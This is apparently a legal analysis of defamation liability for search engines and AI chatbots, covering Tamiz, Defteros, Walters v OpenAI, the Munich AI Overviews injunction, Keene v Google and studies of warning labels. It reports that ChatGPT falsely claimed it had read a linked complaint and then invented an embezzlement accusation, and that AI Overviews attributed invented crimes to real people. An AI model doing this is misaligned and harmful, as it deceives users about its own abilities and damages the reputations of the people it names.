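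The Court of Appeal in London cast some doubt on Eady's approach in *Tamiz v Google Inc*. Payam Tamiz had sued over anonymous comments on a blog hosted by Blogger, Google's blogging service. Eady had compared Google to the owner of a wall that vandals cover with graffiti, but Richards (2013) thought a notice board was a better comparison.

He took it from *Byrne v Deane*, a 1937 case in which someone put an allegedly defamatory verse on a golf club's wall. The owners had not written it, but the court found evidence that they took part in publishing it by leaving it there. Google likewise provided the board, set the terms for using it and could easily take a notice down. If Google left a defamatory comment up for longer than was reasonable after a complaint, a court might infer that it had made itself responsible for the comment.

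More than a month passed after Tamiz complained about two of the comments before the blogger removed them. Tamiz still lost, because few people were likely to have read the comments during that time and any damage was trivial.

Richards did not overrule *Designtechnica*, and he mentioned that Google could remove a blog as a difference between its blogging service and its search engine. But he rejected Eady's view that a company plays a purely passive role if it doesn't have to do anything to keep the words available. A High Court judge today could follow *Designtechnica* but would not be bound to. Much would depend on how easily the company could remove the words.

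### Google v Defteros: the link and the words around it

A search result also contains a link, and Australian law treats the link more leniently than the text. In 2004 *The Age*, a Melbourne newspaper, reported criminal charges against the lawyer George Defteros. Prosecutors withdrew the charges the following year, but in 2016 a search for his name still produced a link to the article. He sued Google over what the article said, and the trial judge awarded him A$40,000. She compared Google to a librarian who fetches a book and marks the page.

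In *Google LLC v Defteros* (2022), the High Court of Australia reversed the decision by five votes to two, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *Only the link*. Kiefel and Gleeson, whose reasons Gageler adopted, held that a link shows that something exists without communicating its contents. They compared Google to a person who gives directions to a shop that sells a defamatory magazine. Keane, dissenting, thought this overlooked the purpose of a search engine. He reasoned that Google had designed its software to take users to linked pages almost instantly, and that the software had worked as intended.

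The majority confined the ruling to results that are not defamatory in themselves. UTS (2022), an Australian university, notes that the ruling did not concern defamatory snippets, defamatory words in the link or paid results. Gageler added that a link might amount to publication if the text around it enticed people to click. He cited a Victorian case about a man who pointed passers-by to a placard. Not all courts treat links so leniently. Lenczner Slaght (2026), a Canadian law firm, reports that the Court of Appeal of Québec held that search engines may be liable for listing links to content that is undisputedly false and defamatory.

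At most, *Defteros* could protect the links in a chatbot's replies. If the chatbot writes that a charity director stole money and links to a newspaper, the accusation is in the reply itself, so the director does not need to sue over the link.

### Statutory protection

Two English statutes protect people who help to spread a libel that someone else has written. Under section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996, a defendant has a defence by proving three things:

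1. It was not the author, editor or publisher of the statement.
2. It took reasonable care over the publication.
3. It did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was contributing to the publication of a defamatory statement.

The Act defines these roles more narrowly than everyday speech does. An *author* is the originator of the statement, and an *editor* has editorial or equivalent responsibility for its content or for the decision to publish it. A *publisher* is a commercial publisher, whose business is issuing material to the public. Someone who only runs a system that others use to retrieve or copy a statement is not its author, editor or publisher under the Act.

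In *Tamiz*, Richards agreed with Eady that Google was not a commercial publisher of the comments on Blogger. He was less sure that it could meet the third condition after the complaint, which gave it reason to know what it was helping to publish. In *Designtechnica*, Eady remarked that if he was wrong and Google did publish its snippets, he could not easily see how it would meet even the first condition.

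Section 10 of the Defamation Act 2013 goes further and prevents a court from hearing a claim against someone who was not the author, editor or publisher, in the 1996 Act's sense, unless it is not reasonably practicable to sue someone who was. A person defamed in a blog comment must therefore normally sue the commenter, and can sue the hosting company only if that is not reasonably practicable, for example because nobody can trace the commenter.

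These protections fit generated text badly. If a model invents an allegation, there is usually no earlier writer to sue. A developer could argue that the user originated the statement by asking for it, but a user who only asks "Who is this person?" has not supplied any allegation. A court might treat the developer as the originator, because its software composed the sentence, or as a commercial publisher, because its business is supplying text to the public. Even if the court found no author, editor or publisher, section 10 would probably not block the claim, because the claimant would have nobody else to sue.

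The exception for those who run a retrieval system might cover a chatbot that finds a newspaper article and quotes it. It is much harder to apply to a summary in the model's own words, because a system cannot retrieve a statement that did not exist before. European rules that protect companies hosting other people's content have the same limitation. Binns and Edwards explain that these rules cover material that users provide, and chatbot users provide only the prompts.

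### What a chatbot shares with a search page

Search engines and language models both respond within seconds to what a user types, and no employee checks the result first. The same false statement may appear in response to a different question, and neither company has a simple way to prevent that. If an English judge followed *Designtechnica* closely, a developer might not be a publisher, even after a complaint. Wills warns that small differences between old English and Canadian decisions may have large consequences when courts apply them to generated text.

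But a snippet copies someone else's words, while a model composes its own. The word "scam" was on the forum before Google displayed it, so the training company could sue the forum, and did. Eady relied on that remedy, and on the idea that Google was only pointing users to information elsewhere. A sentence that a model has invented doesn't do that. The older cases that excuse distributors do not fit either. In *Emmens v Pottle*, an 1885 decision that both Eady and Richards discussed, the court excused newspaper sellers who had not written or printed the libel and did not know it was there. A developer may not know what its model has written, but it built and trained the model.

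Search results and chatbot replies also look different to a reader. A search page lists several results with separate titles and web addresses, so the reader can see that they come from different places. Odd results, such as Brando and the tram, show that the matching is loose. A chatbot usually gives one continuous answer, in which an invented detail reads just like an accurate one. Trkulja's readers also had to infer from a row of photographs that he was a criminal, whereas a chatbot can state it outright. The High Court's reasons for letting his claim proceed therefore apply more strongly to a chatbot's reply. Courts in Munich and Chicago have considered Google's AI Overviews, which combine the two formats by placing a generated summary above ordinary search results.

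Richards's notice board is an imperfect comparison for a chatbot, because a chatbot writes a new reply for each user, while a notice stays on display for everyone to read. But his reasoning depended on control, and a developer has more control over its model than Google had over the forum. Filtering a name is a form of control, even if it works imperfectly. A developer that ignored a clear complaint would struggle to argue that it was as powerless as Eady believed Google to be.

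## Walters v OpenAI (2025): disclaimers and a reader who doubted

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI over an accusation that ChatGPT invented while a journalist was using it to summarise a lawsuit. Unlike the words in a Google extract, the accusation did not come from someone else's website. OpenAI argued that its warnings about mistakes meant no reasonable reader could have taken the reply as fact, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia agreed. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026), a commentary by an associate at an English solicitors' firm, ranks the case among the most significant rulings so far on defamation and generative AI.

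### The exchange of 3 May 2023

Fred Riehl edited AmmoLand.com, a website about gun rights, and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a gun-rights organisation. On 3 May 2023 SAF sued Bob Ferguson, the attorney general of Washington State, alleging that his office had violated SAF's civil rights while investigating it. Riehl received a press release with a link to the *complaint*, the document that sets out a claimant's case in an American court. Walters, Riehl's friend for more than a decade, was not a party to the lawsuit.

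OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs the exchange from the chat logs. Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then opened a new chat, pasted only the link and asked for a list of the accusations. A second later ChatGPT replied that it did "not have access to the internet" and could not read or retrieve documents.

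Riehl entered the link again. This time ChatGPT replied that it had reviewed the document, which it summarised as a case about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of SAF. Riehl asked again whether it could read the link. ChatGPT answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters. When Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, ChatGPT supplied one.

Walters's *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) adds that ChatGPT produced the full text of a complaint in a case called *Gottlieb v Walters*. In it, SAF's founder, Alan Gottlieb, accused Walters of taking the organisation's money and manipulating its records to hide this. No such case existed, and Walters had never been SAF's treasurer or chief financial officer.

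Riehl searched online for the accusation and found nothing. The case number ChatGPT had given belonged to an unrelated case. He asked for news reports, and ChatGPT replied that its knowledge cutoff was September 2021. He then called Gottlieb, who told him the story was "completely made up". When Riehl challenged ChatGPT, it replied that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint against Walters.

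According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*, Riehl took about an hour and a half to establish that the claims were false. The next day he and Walters entered the same prompts but could not reproduce the error. Walters sued OpenAI on 5 June.

### Three grounds for the judgment

OpenAI first asked the Superior Court of Gwinnett County to dismiss the claim at an early stage. The judge refused in January 2024, and the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* gives no detailed reasons. OpenAI then applied for *summary judgment*, which ends a case without a trial if the parties do not genuinely dispute any fact that matters.

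Judge Tracie Cason granted it on 19 May 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a summary by an American law firm, sets out her three grounds, each of which was enough to defeat the claim:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating actual facts about Walters.
2. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault.
3. Walters had no damages to recover.

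A claimant in Georgia must prove at least negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher in its position would have. Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements". Cason replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, which would be "strict liability, not negligence" (judgment quoted in Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*).

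OpenAI's expert had testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters offered no evidence of what more a reasonable publisher would have done. Goldman, an American law professor, points out that this way of measuring care favours OpenAI, because the biggest company more or less sets the industry's standard.

Cason also held that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights. American constitutional law therefore required him to prove *actual malice*, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. Walters argued that the warnings proved this, because OpenAI kept telling users that ChatGPT made mistakes but continued to run it. Cason wanted evidence about this particular reply. According to *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from the American think tank AEI,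 she found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the reply would probably be false.

The ruling on damages was the simplest. Walters had testified that he was not claiming any harm, and he had told friends about the "massive publicity" the case had brought him. He had also never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a claimant can recover punitive damages.

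### A reasonable reader "in Riehl's position"

Cason's ruling on meaning is the most useful for other countries because it depends less on American rules about fault. In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it "as describing actual facts about the plaintiff". Cason asked how "a reasonable user like Riehl" would have understood the reply, rather than users in general, and she relied on several facts about him and his chat that would not apply to many other users.

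| What Cason relied on | Would an ordinary user have it? |
|---|---|
| Warnings on the site and in the terms of use that ChatGPT could be wrong | Yes, although few people would have the terms in mind |
| A reply that ChatGPT could not open the link | Only if the product cannot reach the web, and many now can |
| A reply that its knowledge stopped in September 2021 | Only if the user happened to ask something that prompted it |
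| Experience of "flat-out fictional" replies | Many regular users, but not new ones |
| Prior knowledge of the real lawsuit | Rarely, because people usually ask about what they do not know |
| Research showing within 90 minutes that the reply was false | Only if the user doubted the reply and was able to check it |

The reply about the link is the best support for the ruling. It concerned the document Riehl wanted ChatGPT to summarise, so a careful user would have distrusted any summary. But ChatGPT then said it had reviewed the document, and answered yes when Riehl asked whether it could read the document. Riehl testified that he stopped believing ChatGPT lacked internet access because its later replies were so convincing. The reply about September 2021 came later in the chat, so it could not have made him doubt the accusation when he first read it.

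Cason also cited expert evidence that Riehl had contributed to the error. *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (Dori, 2025) quotes the expert's criticism of Riehl's prompting and his "choice to ignore ChatGPT's warnings about its limitations". The criticism may be fair to Riehl, but it is an odd reason for Walters to lose, because Walters had no control over what Riehl typed.

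A more basic problem is that the ruling confuses whether a reader *understands* a sentence as a claim of fact with whether the reader *believes* it. If a neighbour tells you that your accountant has gone to prison, you may doubt it and call the accountant's office, because you understood the remark as a factual claim that might be true. Cason wrote that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the output was stating actual facts "without attempting to verify it". But people do not try to verify a parody, and Riehl's phone call to Gottlieb suggests that he took the reply as a claim about the real world and wanted to check it.

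Georgia law partly explains why Cason did not separate the two. OpenAI cited Georgia cases for the rule that a statement is not defamatory if nobody who received it believed it. Under that rule, Riehl's private doubts could defeat the claim even if most people would have believed the statement.

### What Riehl believed

The parties disagreed about this too. OpenAI pointed to passages in Riehl's testimony where he called the replies "nonsensical" and said he knew they were wrong. He had the real complaint, and he knew that Walters had never managed SAF's finances. Walters pointed to other passages, where Riehl called the replies "very convincing" and said "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl had also consulted his business partner, who agreed that the story might be true and suggested asking Gottlieb.

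These accounts are easier to reconcile than either side suggested. Riehl knew at once that ChatGPT was not describing SAF's lawsuit against Ferguson, but he testified that at one point he thought it might have found a different lawsuit, against Walters, in files not on the public internet. OpenAI responded in a footnote that no reasonable user could have read the output that way and that Walters had not based his claim on that theory.

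Even so, a reader can be certain that a summary describes the wrong lawsuit and still wonder whether a friend has stolen money. On an application for summary judgment, the judge must view the facts in the light most favourable to the party resisting it. Riehl's evidence was mixed enough that a jury should probably have decided what he believed. OpenAI would still have won, because Walters could not rebut its argument on damages and had little evidence of negligence.

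### OpenAI's case for the warnings

OpenAI's argument about meaning started from the orthodox principle that courts read a statement in context, and the context here included warnings. Throughout the chat, a line directly below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl had seen a similar warning when he signed up or logged in. He had also accepted the terms of use twice, the second time when he bought a subscription on the day of the exchange. The terms included an instruction to check the accuracy of the output, with human review where appropriate.

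OpenAI cited American cases in which cautious wording had stopped a statement from being defamatory. In one, the writer had used wording such as "could" and "we do not know". In another, the statement carried a disclaimer about the accuracy of the information it reported. OpenAI argued that its own warnings were just as clear and described exactly the kind of mistake ChatGPT had made. Google has since made a similar argument about its AI Overviews.

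Practical reasons also favour giving weight to warnings. OpenAI's expert said that checking replies for accuracy as the model produced them would destroy the benefit of getting new text in seconds. If the law ignores warnings, a developer that is honest about its errors is no better off than one that hides them. The AEI article praises the ruling for encouraging companies to warn users and reduce errors, and for encouraging journalists to check what they print. A journalist who repeats a false reply without checking it can be sued instead of the developer.

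That works best when the user is a journalist. A landlord or an employer may act on a reply without publishing it, which leaves the person accused in it with nobody to sue except the developer. A warning also costs the developer almost nothing. Goldman observes that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to prevent liability, there is no point in bringing this kind of case.

### "This may be wrong" and "this is fiction"

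Walters compared OpenAI to "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who admits to not knowing whether a story is true but tells it anyway. He argued that none of the cases OpenAI cited involved a generic disclaimer attached to a plain statement of fact. In one, a company had given its opinion that its opponent's lawsuit was a device to avoid paying. Another concerned a prediction of what an audit "should prove". ChatGPT, by contrast, had produced a plain statement that Gottlieb was suing Walters for embezzlement. Walters added that OpenAI offered the product as a research tool, and that people who use research tools expect facts.

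The American law professor Eugene Volokh argued against relying on such disclaimers in *Large Libel Models* (2023), nearly two years before the judgment. He imagines a newspaper reporting that its research shows a named man to be a child molester. He argues that the newspaper could not escape liability by adding "though be warned that this might be inaccurate", and that a general front-page warning that it sometimes makes mistakes would help even less. He adds that a contract with users would not protect an AI company either, because the person accused in the reply has not agreed to it.

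Volokh supports this with the American version of the repetition rule. Someone who passes on a rumour is liable for it even if they call it a rumour and so warn listeners that it may be false. Under a standard American statement of the law, a person can be liable for repeating an allegation even while saying that they do not believe it. Volokh argues that if open disbelief does not prevent liability, acknowledging that a statement may be wrong cannot prevent it either.

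He contrasts this with labelling a text as fiction or parody, which may well be effective. A text labelled "This is fiction" makes no claim about the world, whereas one labelled "This may be wrong" still makes a claim, though it might be false. If a user asks for a comic story in which a real mayor robs a bank, the request shows that the reply is invented. But if the user asks whether the mayor has a criminal record, a warning about accuracy does not make the answer a story.

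A fiction label doesn't always protect a publisher either. Walters cited *Smith v Stewart*, a Georgia case which held that calling a book a novel does not rule out defamation if readers could reasonably take parts of it as fact. But Volokh thinks AI companies are unlikely to use such a label, because it would be a "poor business model". They advertise their products as generally reliable and admit only a risk of error.

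#### How unreliable does a source have to be?

OpenAI's argument is stronger if people think ChatGPT is nearly worthless as a source, rather than just fallible. Nobody takes a random string of words as an accusation, even if it contains a name and a crime. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk* quotes the law professor Orin Kerr, who had suggested that no one who tried ChatGPT could think its output was accurate.

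Volokh answered that reasonable readers need not know how these programs work or have tested them. They may well think a model is imperfect but much better than a fortune-teller. He cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4, released in 2023, which warned that invented statements can become more dangerous as a model improves, because users learn to trust it. Tedone makes the same point about disclaimers. The assumption behind Cason's ruling may become harder to defend as people rely on AI in their work and stop checking its output.

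Kerr's suggestion was more plausible in 2023, when Riehl's version of ChatGPT could not search the web. If the product becomes more accurate while the warning stays the same, readers have better reason to discount the warning. So a developer whose model is right 99 times out of 100 has a weaker argument that readers would not take its output as fact than one whose model is usually wrong, although it has a much stronger argument that it took care.

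Some of Volokh's readers replied that users who believe ChatGPT are solely to blame for doing so. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties*, he imagines a gossip paper, the *Daily Tattler*, that falsely reports a rumour about a doctor's conviction. Patients who believe it may be foolish, but the doctor cannot sue them for staying away. The paper is liable for libel if a reasonable reader would have taken the story as a factual claim.

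Volokh takes one argument for the companies seriously. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* describes AI output as a useful "first stab" at research, which gives the user a tentative analysis. Riehl used the reply this way, as a lead that he checked before publishing anything. But this is a better reason for Parliament or a court to create a defence than for holding that the reply stated no facts, because a tentative analysis can still state facts.

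### Experiments on warnings

OpenAI's argument also assumes that warnings affect how people respond to a chatbot's answers. Recent experiments suggest that general warnings do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of people using AI for tasks such as choosing a car or finding medical information, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it examined.

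In one of these studies, Kıyak and colleagues had medical students use ChatGPT to help them diagnose patients. Only some students saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and it made no significant difference to how far they followed ChatGPT's advice. Spearing and colleagues tested whether warnings and information about sources reduced the influence of AI-generated misinformation. Drawing attention to the source made people more sceptical of AI in general, but did not significantly reduce the influence of the particular false statements. This is close to Volokh's point, because someone can agree that chatbots are unreliable and still think worse of the person named in a reply.

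*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a larger experiment with a similar result. Labels changed what people thought of a chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The researchers recruited 2,800 people online, 700 for each of four conditions, and analysed the results from 2,610. Everyone used the same version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Three groups saw a label in a permanent banner above the chat, and one saw none. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, which is small, so they would probably have noticed any substantial effect on influence. However, they tested flattery, not false statements about other people.

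In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026), a high-school student, tested whether a disclaimer's position changes its influence on readers. Fifty-two people read short passages about finance, medicine and AI, and gave 378 ratings. Each passage had no disclaimer, a disclaimer in ordinary or bold type at the end, or a banner at the top. The position made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. Some thought the warning showed that the AI was honest about its limits, and trusted it more. This evidence is weak because the sample was small and the ratings can hardly have measured the disclaimer's influence well. People gave it an average influence of 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, against 3.40 for the bold one.

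More specific help seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who told users where an AI system tended to fail. Users then caught more of its errors in three kinds of task. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people were better at detecting false output when the researchers showed them web search results about it. They also rated the system lower once they saw its mistakes, which gives developers a commercial reason to prefer a vague warning.

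Most of these experiments concerned health, purchases or personal advice, so they are only indirect evidence about accusations against a named person. They still cast doubt on OpenAI's assumption that a disclaimer below the text box changes how a reasonable person understands the text above it.

### The same claim in England

An English judge would have asked what the output meant to the ordinary reasonable reader, not to a reader "in Riehl's position". Riehl's seat on SAF's board, his copy of the complaint and his experience with ChatGPT would have been irrelevant to that meaning.

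OpenAI might have tried to reintroduce some of this through *McAlpine v Bercow*, arguing that if the hypothetical reader of a tweet knows what the writer's followers know, the hypothetical reader of a private chat knows what its only user knows. The argument would probably fail, because it would replace an objective test with an inquiry into what one person knew. The judge could still draw inferences from the chat itself. Someone who pastes a link to a legal document and asks for a list of accusations is evidently doing research and likely expects facts.

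The judge could also take account of common knowledge, which by now surely includes the fact that chatbots make mistakes. But everybody knows that newspapers make mistakes too, and English courts have never treated that as a reason not to read news reports as statements of fact.

#### What the warnings would do to the meaning

The line below the text box was on the screen with the reply, so an English judge would probably read the two together. But the terms of use were in a separate document that Riehl had accepted before the chat began, and nothing in the reply referred him back to it. On Nicklin's reasoning about links in *Poulter*, the ordinary reasonable reader probably would not have had the terms in mind.

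Even the line on the screen is a weak antidote, because unlike the explanation in *Charleston* it does not identify what is false. ChatGPT's reply that it could not open the link came much closer to a correction. If that reply had been repeated beside the summary, with a statement that the summary was a guess, OpenAI would have had a strong case. But an English judge would read the chat as a whole, including ChatGPT's later statements that it had read the document.

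The warnings might have made the meaning less serious, as Sonia Poulton's caution did in *Hemming v Poulton*, although her caution was about one particular allegation. ChatGPT had also attributed the accusation to a lawsuit, but under the repetition rule this would not have helped OpenAI much. An English judge might have found that the reply meant Walters was guilty of embezzlement, or at least that there were reasonable grounds to suspect him, and either meaning would have been a statement of fact.

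#### Fault

English libel law, unlike Georgia's, does not require a claimant to prove negligence. As in the Artemus Jones case, OpenAI could have been liable even if it had taken care and nobody there knew what ChatGPT had written. Walters would not have had to prove malice either, even though he was a public figure.

OpenAI's care would be relevant only to certain defences, which OpenAI would have to prove. Under section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996, evidence that OpenAI led the industry might show reasonable care, but it would not help if the court treated OpenAI as the statement's author, editor or publisher. Walters would also have had to show that OpenAI published the reply, and Tedone considers publication one of the hardest questions in this area.

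#### Serious harm

Walters would almost certainly have lost in England anyway, because he could not have shown serious harm. One person read the accusation, checked it the same day and told nobody that it was true. Riehl's disbelief would have been good evidence on serious harm, though inadmissible on meaning. Tedone agrees that a claimant would struggle where the only reader does not believe the statement, but is more interested in whether an English court would reach Cason's result for the same reasons.

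The reasons for the claim's failure would matter to the next claimant. If general warnings prevent a reply from being read as a statement of fact, a person whom ChatGPT falsely accuses has no claim even when the reader believes the accusation. If the claim fails only for lack of serious harm, a different reader could change the result. Suppose an employer asks a chatbot about a job candidate, reads that she embezzled money from a charity, and gives the job to someone else. That one reader might be enough to establish serious harm. She would struggle to find out, though, because the employer may never tell her why she was rejected and the chatbot may never give the same answer again.

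## Google's AI Overviews in Munich and Chicago (2026)

An AI Overview is a generated summary that Google displays above its ordinary search results, with links to web pages on the same subject. Its reader has usually just typed a few words into Google, whereas Fred Riehl chose to use a chatbot and knew from experience that it made things up. In 2026 Google argued before courts in Munich and Chicago that readers could use the links to check a false summary. Neither court thought this defeated the claim, although both rulings came at an early stage.

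### The Munich publishers and the word "scam"

The claimants in Munich were a German publishing house that runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and its subsidiary GeraMond, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. On 20 January 2026 someone searched for "Verlagshaus24" with the word *Betrugsmasche* (scam). Google's autocomplete suggested that word to people who typed the shop's name.

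The official German text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), reproduces the overview. The overview began with "Ja" ("Yes") and described the shop as known for dubious business practices, especially subscription traps. Bullet points listed the features of the "alleged" scam, including ignored letters and frequent changes of name. The overview then advised readers not to pay unjustified demands and to be extremely careful.

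A search six days later produced different wording and a new accusation, that the shop billed people for "Premium Gold Packages" after phone calls many of them could not remember. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that was about another business and did not mention the publishers. The software had apparently combined information about companies with similar names.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they submitted. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. During the dispute, the software also generated overviews that corrected the error, with a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business.

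The court granted an interim injunction on 28 May, without a full trial. Journalists reported it on 12 June, including Connor (2026) in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. The publishers relied on a company's right to protect its reputation, which German courts derive from the civil code and the constitution. They could not use data protection law, because the GDPR protects only human beings.

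### Why the overview was Google's own statement

In German law, someone whose own conduct unlawfully damages a reputation is a *direct infringer*, and a court can order them to stop even if they were not at fault. Someone who only contributes to another person's wrong is an *indirect infringer* and has lighter duties. Google argued that it was at most an indirect infringer, because its software merely displayed other people's information. Under earlier rulings of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a search engine must act on ordinary search results only after a complaint reveals an infringement that is obvious at first glance.

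Munich Regional Court I (2026) held that Google was a direct infringer. The overviews reworded the search results under new headings, and the opening "Yes" answered the user's query, which a list of links cannot do. The court gave even more weight to the fact that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the businesses accused of the scam, so it attributed the connection to Google. It added that only Google could influence the algorithms behind the overviews.

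The Federal Court of Justice had treated search engines leniently because the internet would be unusable without them and because a search company cannot investigate pages written by strangers. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied. People can use the internet without AI Overviews, and Google can check an overview by comparing it with the pages it cites. That comparison would have exposed the error here. Google told the court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but did not explain why or offer evidence.

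The judges were also concerned that the publishers might have nobody else to sue, since the law firm had written nothing about them. If Google had to act only on obvious errors, nobody would be answerable for a false statement that takes some checking to expose. The rulings on Google's snippets suggest that English law may already have this gap. The Munich court avoided it by making the company that generated the statement responsible.

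In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno finds the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The theory is easy to accept where no source contains the statement, but harder where an overview faithfully summarises a false page. The court came close to the harder case when Google traced some of the accusations to customer reviews. It held that Google had made those accusations its own by rewording them. An English court could reach the same result through the repetition rule, but only after deciding that Google was a publisher.

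The German test is whether a reasonable average user would think the company had taken responsibility for the content. English law does not use its hypothetical reader to decide who published a statement, so an English judge could agree with everything the Munich court found about the overviews' appearance and still have to apply *Designtechnica* and *Tamiz*.

### Readers who stop at the front page

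Google also argued that sensible users would see from the links that the summary was based on other people's pages, and would know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users could check, but held that a person who makes a statement is not normally excused because others could disprove it by further research.

The Munich court relied on German cases about *Titelseitenleser*, or "front-page readers", who glance at a magazine's cover without opening it. If the words on the cover make sense on their own, German law protects the person described against the impression those words leave on such readers. The same applies to the short teasers that websites use to advertise articles. The judges thought an AI Overview was similar, because it makes a complete statement and gives users no reason to look further.

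Anne Charleston and Ian Smith made much the same argument in the House of Lords and lost. English libel law is therefore less favourable to claimants on this point. The difference may be smaller for a link than for a newspaper article, because an English court does not automatically assume that the reader has opened a link.

The court added that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. This goes a little too far, since people might check only the answers that matter to them. But Google offers the feature to save people from reading several pages, so it can hardly expect most of them to read the pages anyway.

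The court found that the overview itself contained no indication that it might be unreliable, although users could open a box of explanations by clicking on three dots beside it. The court did not decide what would happen if a clear warning appeared in the text. The judgment is therefore narrower than the account in Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers*, which reports that the court found a disclaimer insufficient.

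### Facts, opinions and the injunction

The court examined the accusations one by one. German courts, like English ones, decide how a reasonable audience would understand the words and then classify them as fact or opinion. The main test for a statement of fact is whether evidence could prove it true or false.

| Accusation | Classification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Known for dubious business practices | Opinion, based on a false connection with other businesses | Forbidden |
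| Lures customers into subscription traps | Opinion, with no facts to support it | Forbidden |
| Connected with the other businesses | Fact, and false | Forbidden |
| Bills customers after phone calls that never took place | Fact, and false | Forbidden |
| Demands payment twice, changes its name, ignores letters | Fact, which Google could not prove | Forbidden |
| Works with a debt collection agency | Fact, but not damaging enough for Google to have to prove it | Allowed |

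The first classification is surprising, because whether a business is widely known for something is a question of fact. The judges recognised this but thought the value judgement in "dubious" outweighed it. An English judge might disagree, but the honest opinion defence would probably have failed anyway, because the main fact behind the opinion was false.

The court also gave the opinions less protection because they came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. In the court's view, Google offered the overviews mainly as a commercial service and only secondarily to take part in public debate. The court accepted that Google could in principle rely on freedom of expression, but held that the publishers' interests outweighed it in this case. Security Management therefore overstates the ruling when it takes it to mean that AI statements have no free speech protection.

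The publishers also asked for an order against the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court refused because it found no such statement in the overviews. This looks like a mistake, since the first overview ended by warning of a "known scheme" of exactly this kind. The court added that German law forbids an implied assertion only if it is factual and readers cannot avoid inferring it. English law is more generous to claimants on implied meaning, because a court needs only to find that the ordinary reasonable reader would draw the inference.

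The injunction covers eight statements about the publishing house and seven about GeraMond, as the overviews presented them. Each breach could cost Google up to €250,000. The order is not limited to Germany, and it applies even though the overviews had stopped appearing. Google had not given a binding promise to stop, and it could not rule out that the software would produce the statements again.

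Google said it was reviewing the decision, "which is not yet final", and Security Management reports that Google will appeal. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*, an entry in a tracker of technology regulation, lists the injunction as in force since 28 May. An appeal would go to the higher regional court in Munich. German procedure allows no further appeal in interim proceedings, so the Federal Court of Justice could consider AI Overviews only in a full action.

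### Keene v Google: a life sentence "according to Wikipedia"

James Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiring to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. He agreed to gather evidence in prison for the FBI against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in exchange for a pardon. His later memoir about it became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), a post by Eugene Volokh, quotes the Chicago court's account of what happened when people searched for Keene.

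Keene alleges that in May and June 2025 at least four AI Overviews made false statements about him. A search for "Jimmy Keene net worth" could return a statement that he was serving life without parole for murdering three women. A search for "Is Jimmy Keene still alive" returned a statement that he was in a prison in Butner, North Carolina. The software had presumably attributed to Keene the sentence of the man he informed on. Each overview linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), one overview attributed the life sentence to Wikipedia by name. Keene complained three times. He says Google apologised each time and blamed its AI.

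Google asked Judge Thomas Durkin to dismiss the claim. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), a legal news report, Google argued in a brief of 12 January 2026 that the overviews' disclaimers would stop ordinary users from believing that they conveyed facts. OpenAI had won in Georgia with a similar argument. Google also described its overviews as "starting points" and said that users could easily check the linked page.

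#### What Durkin decided

On 14 September Durkin let the claim proceed over three of the four overviews. He excluded the one that described Keene as convicted of drug trafficking, presumably because it was too close to the truth. At this stage an American judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so Durkin decided only that Keene had a plausible case that readers would take the other overviews as fact.

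Google maintained that every overview carries a notice that it "may include mistakes". But Keene's complaint and its exhibits did not include one, and test searches run by his lawyer showed none. Durkin treated this as a dispute of fact to resolve later and ignored the alleged disclaimer for the time being, so Google can raise the argument again.

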